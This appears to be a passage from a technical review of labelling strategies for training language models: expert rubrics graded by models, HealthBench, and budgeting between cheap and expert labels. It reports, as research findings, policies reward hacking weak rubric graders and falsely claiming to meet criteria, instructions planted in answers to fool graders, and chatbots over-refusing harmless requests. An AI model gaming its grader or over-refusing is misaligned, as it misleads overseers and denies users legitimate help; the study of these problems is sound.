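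These differences mostly disappeared once the researchers trained a policy on the data. Across four settings of the weights in two regions, each score for users seen in training varied by no more than 0.13 points. One reason is that human labels count as perfectly accurate in the table, so a group that receives more of them automatically scores higher. Choosing pairs by expected error still helped: with human labels on a fifth of the comparisons, it achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from having humans label them all, compared with 50% to 59% for an existing active selection method.

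The "human" labels came from synthetic datasets, so the experiment leaves out the cost of recruiting people. Each label from a small or remote group may cost a developer far more than one from a crowd worker, but the selection rule treats every label as costing the same.

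## Experts write grading criteria that a model applies

The Skywork annotators judged pairs of answers, and models extended their judgments to similar pairs. An expert can instead write down what a good answer must contain and leave all the judging to a model. Writing this list, called a *rubric*, takes much longer than judging one pair, but the model can then apply it to every later answer to the same prompt.

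### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also subtract points for things an answer should avoid.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient in the first four hours when the patient's blood is far too acidic. A standard formula puts the full correction at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The table uses five of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly simplified, to grade two invented answers. The "full-dose" answer calculates the 780 correctly and recommends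 giving all of it. The "short" answer recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no working.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
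| Reward | 20 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

Training on this reward would favour the answer with the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how, under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group critical criteria so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets all of them. If the dose, the formula, the steps and the patient's data formed one group worth 16 points, the full-dose answer would score 0 and the short one 0.20. Another remedy is to show the grader the whole list and ask for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

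### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics built to evaluate models, not to train them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades responses against these criteria.

OpenAI checked the grader against 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 criteria that many conversations share. It measured agreement with macro F1, which averages how well the grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and how well it identifies those the answer doesn't meet. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random guessing scores at most 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a score of 0.707 from a recheck on 3,000 of the answers.

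Physicians don't agree with one another much better than that. Their scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, as *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports, and they disagreed on about 22.5% of cases. The check on the grader covers only criteria shared across conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and the grader may be better or worse at those.

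### Training on written criteria

Before HealthBench, OpenAI used written rules to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). The researchers broke these rules down into yes/no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grader estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model.

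The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. They fitted the weights on answers that a model had written to be good or bad in known ways. For the human-feedback baseline, annotators rated four answers to each of the same set of about 6,700 safety prompts.

| Training | Answers with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
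| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Human ratings produced the safest chatbot, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. When the researchers cut the human ratings to 518 answers, the chatbot was slightly less safe than the one trained with rules and refused slightly more harmless requests. But the count of 518 labels understates the human effort behind the rules because it leaves out the time spent writing them and adjusting the grader's instructions. The method also needed a strong grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the next largest 75%.

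This method suits refusals unusually well, because a company can state its policy in advance and a few rules cover thousands of prompts. Medical questions are harder to cover this way. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one list of general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a separate rubric for each.

In their most direct comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 others.

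| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Every kind of rubric did better than the overall score. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers, so experts may help just as much by writing answers as by writing rubrics. In a related test, removing the weights did no harm (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), which suggests that experts needn't spend long choosing them.

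HealthBench favours training with rubrics because it scores answers with the same kind of criteria. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gains may come from the trained model exploiting the grader's mistakes.

Some of the strongest results from 2026 come from Surge AI, a company that sells expert data. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (*ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model sixty times its size without this training. It also improved on two tests written by other groups, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. These figures come from a single training run. The researchers didn't train on cheaper labels for the same prompts, so the results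 don't show how much of the gain required experts.

### Models draft, people check

Having people revise a model's draft costs less than having them write from scratch. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revised rubrics that a model had drafted. Training on the revised rubrics instead of the drafts raised six of the seven reported scores. The two HealthBench scores rose from 46.9 to 51.0 and from 21.2 to 22.9.

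Models seem to be good at listing criteria but worse at making them strict. For *DoGBench* (2026), which tests software documentation, model-written rubrics covered 90.9% of the 242 criteria that the software's maintainers had written independently. When the maintainers later saw the model's extra criteria, they often agreed with ones they had missed. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than the models' own, mainly because people had tightened vague or permissive criteria.

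Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger gap. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Model judges picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with their own, and longer model-written rubrics barely narrowed the gap. The models wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, and rubrics written that way were also the weakest in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that models check explicit instructions well but miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

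Automatic rubrics are improving. *Rubricon* (2026) refines a model's rubrics over two rounds. At every checkpoint, a model trained on the refined rubrics scored higher on HealthBench's physician-written criteria than one trained on rubrics from an earlier automatic method.

### When a rubric pays for itself

Suppose an expert takes 30 minutes to write the criteria for a prompt and 3 minutes to judge one answer. Writing the criteria saves expert time once a model has used them to replace more than 30/3 = 10 of the expert's verdicts with equally useful ones. Training can pass that number the first time a prompt is used, since Gunjal and colleagues' policy generated 16 answers each time it was given a prompt.

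Measured times make rubrics look even more efficient. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for a system that turns recordings of appointments into medical notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the grader, using it, scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite in each of three runs. An accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes, or $29.50, including the time spent on rubrics that failed. The grader applied each rubric used in the study to ten notes from each of seven versions of the system, so each note took about 15 seconds of a clinician's time.

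The biggest uncertainty is whether a rubric verdict is worth as much as a direct one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality. Comparing two documents took a median of 1.9 minutes, and the lawyers preferred the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. Scoring one document against an expert's rubric took 4.7 minutes, and the scores ranked the higher-level document first only 54.2% of the time. If errors are random, the comparison carries about 0.084 bits of information and the ranking from rubric scores about 0.005. If a rubric verdict were worth a sixteenth as much as a direct one, the break-even point would rise from 10 verdicts to about 160. Replacing the lawyers with a model doesn't remove the problem, because all eight models tested as graders also did better with comparisons.

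These figures may understate how well the rubrics did compared with the lawyers. Better documents were usually longer, and a follow-up test suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave the lawyers at about 56%, close to the rubrics, but the adjustment would be unfair to the lawyers if the extra length helped make the documents better. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, adds that no one had checked these rubrics against graded answers.

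The break-even calculation also assumes that an expert would otherwise judge every answer. In training, the usual alternative is a reward model, which also reuses its labels and works on new prompts, whereas a rubric written for one prompt covers only that prompt. The rules did better in Mu and colleagues' run with 518 human ratings, which comes closest to a fair test. To cover more questions, *ClinAlign* has a model turn general principles for health answers into criteria for each question. Applied to additional questions, this method gave HealthBench scores of 27.2 and 52.9, higher than those from the physician-revised rubrics.

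Running the grading model is a minor expense. *Autorubric* (2026) spent about $12 on grading for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. Experts can cost far more than they did in Shah and colleagues' project. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on the reference answer and rubric for each question, which cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, or $177 each. At that price, rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' main dataset would cost $3.5 million, which helps explain why they had a model write them.

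Finally, a rubric becomes less useful as models improve. Over Shah and colleagues' seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 94%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%. Rankings by different clinicians' rubrics also began to agree less, because the notes differed less. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the policy could learn nothing from the rubric on those prompts. An expert then has to write harder criteria, which have to reach break-even in turn.

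### Grader errors

A policy can earn reward for criteria it hasn't met if the grader makes mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the same rubrics with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three stronger models then rechecked the verdicts. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. During training, the scores it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, all three panel models judged 39% unmet early in training and 65% by the end. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

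With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. A stronger grader therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Both graders wrongly passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer implied but didn't state, and accepted a related claim in place of the right one.

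Experts can remove some of these errors by testing each criterion on the grader. Mehta and colleagues' experts edited a sample answer until the correct verdict changed, then checked that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the experts rewrote the criterion to define the term more precisely. Such tests may not stop deliberate attacks. *SoK* cites an experiment in which instructions planted in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time on average.

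A developer without a stronger model to act as the panel can still look for when training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, that gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked.

### Meeting the letter of a criterion

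A policy can also learn to look as if it meets the criteria without meeting them. In *OPD Before RL*, one policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. In response, the researchers regraded the answers with a grader that had to quote supporting text before giving credit.

Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. Mehta and colleagues informally checked a sample of their trained model's answers for empty claims and padding, and found no systematic decline in quality.

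### Missing criteria

Even a perfect grader can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training on medical prompts with the strong grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't have the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

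In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain and 8.6% was on errors or content to avoid. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Models wrote these rubrics, but HealthBench's physicians also put most of the weight, 76%, on things to include. The judges were models too, so the experiment doesn't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer.

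One remedy is to correct scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases, does this. Another is to use the rubric alongside a reward model trained on overall preferences, since raters can object to faults the rubric doesn't list. Mu and colleagues used both for their chatbot, and when they removed the reward model's score on safety prompts, the chatbot refused slightly more harmless requests.

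## Dividing a budget between cheap and expert labels

A rubric saves an expert's time by leaving the judging to a model. A developer can also buy the same kind of label from two sources, one cheap but often wrong and the other expensive but reliable, and must then decide how much to spend on each. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI trained the same model on many mixtures of cheap and expensive labels at a range of budgets and recorded which mixture did best.

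### A price ratio of ten to one

The tasks were yes/no questions adapted from standard language tests, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The tests' own answers served as expert labels. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model. An expert label cost one dollar and a weak label ten cents. (The dollar is only a unit here. Mallen and Belrose have in mind problems where a single expert label costs far more.)

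They trained Llama-3 8B, a model sixteen times the size of the weak labeller, first on the weak labels and then on expert labels for different items. Each stage ended when accuracy on held-out labels of the same kind stopped improving, and the held-out labels counted towards the budget.

Averaged over five tasks, the best split fell into three ranges:

- With $64 or less, the developer should buy only weak labels.
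- With $256 to $512, a mixture works best.
- With $1,024 or more, the developer should buy only expert labels.

A budget of $64 buys 64 expert labels or 640 weak ones. Neither is enough to finish training, but weak labels push the model in roughly the right direction, so 640 of them improve it more than 64 expert labels would. By $256, the developer can buy enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly everything it can from them, and the remaining money is better spent on expert labels. At $1,024, the developer can buy enough expert labels to finish training without weak ones.

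Mallen and Belrose give exact figures for three of the tasks. They report the best shares as fractions of the *number* of labels, which can mislead when one kind of label costs ten times as much as the other, so the table also converts them into shares of the money spent.

| Budget | Weak labels, share of number | Weak labels, share of money | What the budget buys | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
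|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 170 weak | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 650 weak | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 47% | 1,220 weak, 135 expert | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 4% | 420 weak, 980 expert | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 4,097 expert | 87% | 88% |

(Guessing would score 50%. Most of the accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points. The label counts assume that the developer spends the whole budget.)

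At $1,025, the best mixture on these three tasks is still 30% weak labels by count, while expert labels alone do best on the five-task average. The two results are close because those weak labels take up only 4% of the money.

The results in the last column come from putting two labelled examples before each question in both training and testing. This raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and it made little difference whether the examples had weak or expert labels. Sending experts the items on which the partly trained model had the lowest confidence helped only at $257, where it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

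### What each half of the mixture adds

Mallen and Belrose repeated the calculation with weak labels at 50 cents and at one cent. The price of weak labels doesn't affect how well expert labels perform alone, so these results help separate the contributions of the two kinds of label.

When weak labels cost 50 cents each, the best way to spend $257 reached only 63%. Spending it all on expert labels was one of the options, so expert labels alone reached at most 63%, compared with 77% for the mixture when weak labels were cheaper. With two examples in the prompt, expert labels alone reached 73%, though with a standard deviation of 10 points.

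Weak labels alone come closer to the mixture. One version of the training method reached 75% with up to 6,500 weak labels, which cost $65 at one cent each. The expert labels in the $257 mixture therefore probably added only a few points. They would have mattered more if the weak labels had been worse. The advantage of mixing shrank further with a better weak labeller, Qwen-1.5 4B, because the weak labels contributed more to the result.

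In that same version of the method, buying only expert labels was still the best use of the largest budget, $4,097, even when one expert label cost as much as a hundred weak ones.

These budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers that the researchers used to train the small model as a weak labeller. Leaving it out is reasonable if the small model only stands in for a hurried person, but a developer who copied the method exactly would spend $8,000 on expert labels before buying any weak ones.

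### Larger models needed fewer expert labels

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, to test how the best split changes with model size. The weak labels came from an older model, davinci-002, and were 70.2% accurate. Llama-3 8B didn't reliably reach high accuracy with 256 or even 1,024 expert labels, but the same numbers of labels elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten expert labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so weak labels were not worth buying for it at any budget.

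The best split therefore moved from quantity towards quality as models got larger. The formula for random errors can't predict this shift. Under that formula, a label that is right 70.2% of the time carries 0.12 bits, so at a tenth of the price it provides about 1.2 times as much information per dollar as a perfect label. That ratio is the same for every budget and model, whereas the best split in these experiments depended on both.

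Mallen and Belrose explain the effect by what the labels are for. After training on a few dozen questions, a model often answers new and unrelated ones correctly, so it must have known much of the material already. The labels mainly show it what is being asked. A more capable model needs fewer hints, and wrong ones are then a waste of money. (A strong model can also end up more accurate than its weak labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.)

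The evidence for this is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested only three models, and GPT-4o-mini, which produced the most striking result, differed from the two Llama models in more than size. OpenAI doesn't publish its size, its fine-tuning service may include its own optimisations, and the model had already been trained extensively to answer questions. The researchers also read GPT-4o-mini's answers from its existing output layer, but trained a new one from scratch for the Llama models. All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

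The explanation also limits the result to cases where the model has already learned the answer and the labels only need to bring it out. A model won't already have learned what a particular company's customers prefer or how a hospital wants its notes written, so there is less reason to expect the number of labels needed for such questions to fall as fast. The tasks were also all yes/no questions, and none was reliable enough to test accuracy above 99%, where expert labels might matter more because they settle the difficult cases.

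If the pattern holds, however, and 16 labels are enough, a developer with $16,000 could spend $1,000 on expert work for each label. Testing would then be the larger expense, because measuring an accuracy of 92% to within 5 points takes about 110 expert labels. The budgets in the experiments didn't include test labels.

### How exact the split has to be

With a budget of $1,025, three versions of the training method all reached 82% accuracy. The basic version used 4% of the budget for weak labels, and the other two used 47%. The versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split, but it suggests accuracy changes little over a wide range of splits.

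That fits *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, which found a wide range of good splits. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. The range of good splits usually widened when an example answer cost up to ten times as much as a preference comparison.

The range also looked wider for larger models, but the researchers warn that this is weak evidence that the split matters less as models grow, because they define "close to the best" as a percentage of the best score. If a small model's best score is 40 and a large one's is 80, a 5% tolerance allows 2 points for the first and 4 for the second, so more splits pass for the large model even if both are equally sensitive to the split.

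The researchers recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the middle of the acceptable range for the larger one. With a 5% tolerance, this gave an acceptable split 94.3% of the time. But one of the five splits spends the whole budget on example answers and another spends it all on comparisons, so a developer has to buy a full budget's worth of each. This doubles the spending on labels to save computing time, which the researchers estimate costs at most a thousandth as much as human labels. The method makes sense only for a developer who already has the data or expects to reuse the result.

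### When free labels do harm

The closest later test of mixing weak and expert labels comes from medical imaging. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) combined expert labels with labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions. The machine labels cost almost nothing, so the choice was whether to use them at all.

One dataset consists of small pictures of lymph-node tissue, and half of the pictures contain cancer. The table reports AUC, the chance that the trained model scores a random cancerous picture above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

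| Expert labels | Expert labels only | With 50,000 machine labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

Machine labels helped a great deal when there were 10 expert labels and did harm when there were 100 or more. The change from help to harm came at 20 to 50 expert labels for photographs of skin lesions and at 250 to 500 for chest X-rays.

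A simple model explains where it comes. Suppose the error from training on n expert labels is αn^(−β), plus an unavoidable part, and the error from training on unlimited machine labels levels off at δ plus the same unavoidable part. The two are equal at

n* = (α/δ)^(1/β)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the switch comes at 100 expert labels. That number rises to 400 if the machine labeller improves enough to halve δ, and falls to 25 if the model being trained learns fast enough to halve α. Progress in AI does both at once, so better models don't automatically favour either kind of label. Mallen and Belrose's experiment on size kept the weak labeller fixed and improved only the model being trained, so it measured only the second effect.

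Training a bigger model can't make up for the labeller's errors. Xu and colleagues tried six model designs with 8 to 89 million parameters on the tissue images, and all six scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when most of the labels came from the machine.

The harm came partly from training on both kinds of labels together and counting every label equally, so 50,000 machine labels outweighed 5,000 expert ones by ten to one. Adding only 1,000 machine labels lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.954, compared with 0.874 when 50,000 were added. Mallen and Belrose trained on the expert labels last, which may correct what the model learned from the weak ones. On the skin photographs, training methods designed for unreliable labels also recovered 0.11 to 0.13 with 1,000 expert labels, about as much as had been lost by adding the machine labels, but the harm still began at the same point.

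Xu and colleagues also directly compared random and systematic label errors. BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of the tissue pictures. When they flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random, the trained model reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. With BiomedCLIP's own mistakes, it stayed near 0.85. Two sets of labels with the same error rate can therefore produce models of very different quality, so a developer can't judge labels by their error rate alone.

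On chest X-rays the result reversed, and random errors were worse than BiomedCLIP's. Each X-ray can have several of 15 labels, most of them rare. If a disease appears in 20 of 1,000 images, flipping 28% of the labels at random leaves about 14 correct positives and 274 false ones. BiomedCLIP's labels only reflected whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but that at least helped identify patients who had some disease.

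The X-ray average also combines very different results for different categories. Machine labels still improved results for pneumonia when 5,000 expert labels were available, but they never helped for the label "no finding", because BiomedCLIP's scores ranked healthy patients below sick ones more often than not. A developer would do better to decide separately for each category whether to use machine labels.

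From these findings, the researchers derive a rule for when to add machine labels. They train a model on the expert labels alone, test it and the machine labeller on the same checking set of just 10 to 50 expert labels, and add the machine labels only if the machine labeller scores higher. The rule was right in 39 of 42 settings.

Two text experiments fit the same pattern. One is in *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), where expert labels were scarce. On four finance and medical tasks, a model trained on 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5 did better than one trained on 600 human labels. Humans labeled the items that were hardest for the model, and their labels also served as examples for GPT-3.5, so the gain didn't come from mixing label sources alone.

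*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) started with more human labels. Models trained on 1,497 of them scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than models trained on the same number of machine labels. Using all 11,451 machine labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The machine labels cost less than 70 cents in total, including the tests to choose a labeller. At the 8.3 cents per label reported for the hate-speech comments, the human labels would have cost about $124. Whether the higher scores justify that expense depends on how serious a mistake would be.

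When people correct machine labels instead of adding their own, the machine's error rate gives a starting point for the budget. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating that rate, setting aside enough human labels to cover it, and adding a 10% buffer because the system won't find every mistake. If the machine is right 80% of the time, people would check 20% of the items plus the buffer. In four of six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels were nearly as accurate as models trained on human labels alone.

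### Noisy comparisons and reward models

All these experiments trained classifiers on questions with right answers. A reward model learns from preference comparisons, and getting better labels means paying for raters who pick the better answer more often. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied the accuracy and number of comparisons separately, using answers from six language models on harmlessness and helpfulness.

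An existing reward model simulated the raters. It chose between two answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between their scores multiplied by β, the rater's skill. For a gap of 1, a rater with β = 0.5 is right 62% of the time, and one with β = 3 is right 95% of the time. Across the experiment's settings, 5% to 38% of labels were wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the original reward model scored that choice.

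Sun and colleagues compared the usual Bradley–Terry training with a simpler method that labels each answer in a pair separately as "won" or "lost", trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. When the rater's skill was fixed at β = 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons and improved more steadily as labels were added.

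The type of label a developer buys should influence the training method. The rate of wrong or disputed labels in ordinary crowd comparisons is usually above 10%, which favours the classifiers, while labels from a careful protocol might favour Bradley–Terry training. An experiment that compares cheap and careful labels using only one of these methods could make one kind of label look worse than it is.

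The researchers didn't account for the cost of accuracy, so their results don't show whether to buy more comparisons or better ones. The simulated errors are also mild, because the simulated rater has no consistent bias and mostly errs when two answers are about equally good, where a mistake does little harm. Real raters who prefer long answers would do more damage at the same error rate.

Accuracy can also rise without better raters. In the researchers' example, a rater is right 67.5% of the time on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Doubling either the rater's skill or the spread in the answers' quality raises this to 77.8%. Comparing answers to *different* prompts can increase the spread, and reward models trained on such pairs did better, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. A simulated rater can make these comparisons easily because it scores each answer separately,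 but a person may have no sensible way to judge whether a poem is better than an explanation of a tax form.

### Buying the truth or a comparison

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, solved a version of the budget problem formally. Two models each predict a number for every item, such as how risky a social media post is, and the predictions are free. For a price of 1, a person says which prediction is closer to the truth. For a price of ρ, an expert finds the truth itself, which also settles which prediction was closer. The constraint is

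ρ × n₁ + n₂ ≤ B

where n₁ is the number of items with a true label, n₂ is the number with only a comparison, and B is the budget. The remaining items have only the models' predictions.

The aim is to estimate some quantity, such as an average or the strength of a relationship, with as little variance as possible. The method works in three steps:

1. Experts label a first batch of items in full. This shows how much of the variation the models' predictions account for and how much more a comparison would add.
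2. The method calculates the variance that each possible split would produce and picks the split with the lowest variance within the budget.
3. After buying the labels, it estimates the quantity from the true labels and uses the comparisons and predictions on the other items to reduce the error.

In the full version, the chance of buying each kind of label depends on the item. In the simpler version, the method picks items at random and decides only how many labels of each kind to buy. With enough data and accurate statistical models, the variance in the simpler version works out as

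U/N + C/(n₁ + n₂) + R/n₁

where N is the total number of items. U is the variation that the predictions account for, C is the extra part that a comparison accounts for, and R is the part that only the truth reveals.

A developer always needs some true labels because buying more comparisons doesn't shrink the last term, which makes the variance grow without limit as n₁ approaches zero. Suppose two models score a request's politeness at 12 and 16. If an annotator says 12 is closer, the developer learns only that the true score is below 14. It could be 13 or 3, and no number of such answers would show which.

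Comparisons are worth buying if

ρ > (C + R) / C

Suppose a comparison accounts for a fifth of the variation that the predictions miss, so C is 20 and R is 80. Comparisons are then worth buying only if a true label costs more than five times as much as a comparison. At ρ = 10, the best split is one comparison for every two true labels. The price of 1,050 comparisons buys either 100 true labels and 50 comparisons or 105 true labels alone. The mixture gives only a 2% reduction in the part of the variance that labels can affect. At ρ = 100, the best split is about four comparisons for each true label, and the reduction is 13%. Even if comparisons were free, the reduction couldn't exceed 20%, the share of the missed variation that they account for.

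Dong and colleagues tried the method on 5,512 requests posted on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Five people had rated the politeness of each request on a scale from 1 to 25, and the researchers treated the average rating as the true value. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the predictions. The goal was to estimate how politeness relates to hedging, the use of phrases such as "maybe" and "I think".

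The researchers used 1,000 requests as the first batch, divided a budget over 2,000 others, and repeated this 100 times. At ρ = 100, the full method gave the narrowest confidence intervals, followed by the simpler version. Both did much better than buying only true labels, with or without the predictions. All the methods' intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. Results at prices of 20, 50 and 200 were similar.

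The researchers calculated the comparisons from human scores instead of collecting them from people, so the comparisons were always correct. They also chose the prices, making an expert label 20 to 200 times as expensive as a comparison. That seems too high for politeness, where each true score was the average of five ratings. If a comparison takes as long as a rating, the ratio is about five. The higher ratios could be realistic for content moderation, the paper's other example, where the alternative to a quick look is a full investigation.

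The first batch is a larger problem because its cost isn't part of the budget and the method doesn't use its labels in the final estimate. In the politeness experiment, this batch contained half as many true labels as labeling all 2,000 requests would have required. The method is therefore worthwhile only when the later collection is much larger than the first batch, or when a developer already has suitable labels from earlier work.

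Dong and colleagues' method estimates a statistical quantity rather than training a reward model, so its formula can't be applied directly to reward models. A reward model has to be right about many different answers, and training it doesn't correct for biased predictions in the same way. True labels would probably still play the same role. Better models would make U a larger share of the total and R a smaller one, so a developer would need fewer true labels for the same precision, but would still need some as long as the predictions and comparisons left anything unexplained.

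## Human raters who know less than the model

The experiments on dividing a budget all had a source of correct labels to buy from. When a model's work is too hard for anyone available to check properly, a developer may be able to buy only flawed labels. Raters who can't check the work properly also tend to make the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone or missing the same hidden flaw, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the errors they share.

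### Systematic error in the budget

Suppose a developer estimates the quality of an answer by averaging n ratings. The expected squared error of that average is

bias² + variance / n

Bias is how far the average rating is from the truth, and variance is how widely individual ratings scatter around that average. Buying more labels reduces only the error from variance.

Suppose a cheap label costs 1 and has a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 1, while a careful label costs 20 and has a bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.25. A budget of B buys either B cheap labels, whose average has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 1/B, or B/20 careful labels, whose average has a mean squared error of 0.0025 + 5/B.

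| Budget | Error, cheap labels | Error, careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.065 | 0.128 |
| 107 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 400 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 0.040 | 0.004 |

For the same money, cheap labels leave a fifth as much random error as detailed ones, so without bias they would be better at any budget. With bias, cheap and detailed labels have equal total error when 4/B = 0.0375, at a budget of about 107. Well beyond that point, buying more cheap labels barely reduces their error. Raising the budget from 400 to 4,000 cuts it by about 5%.

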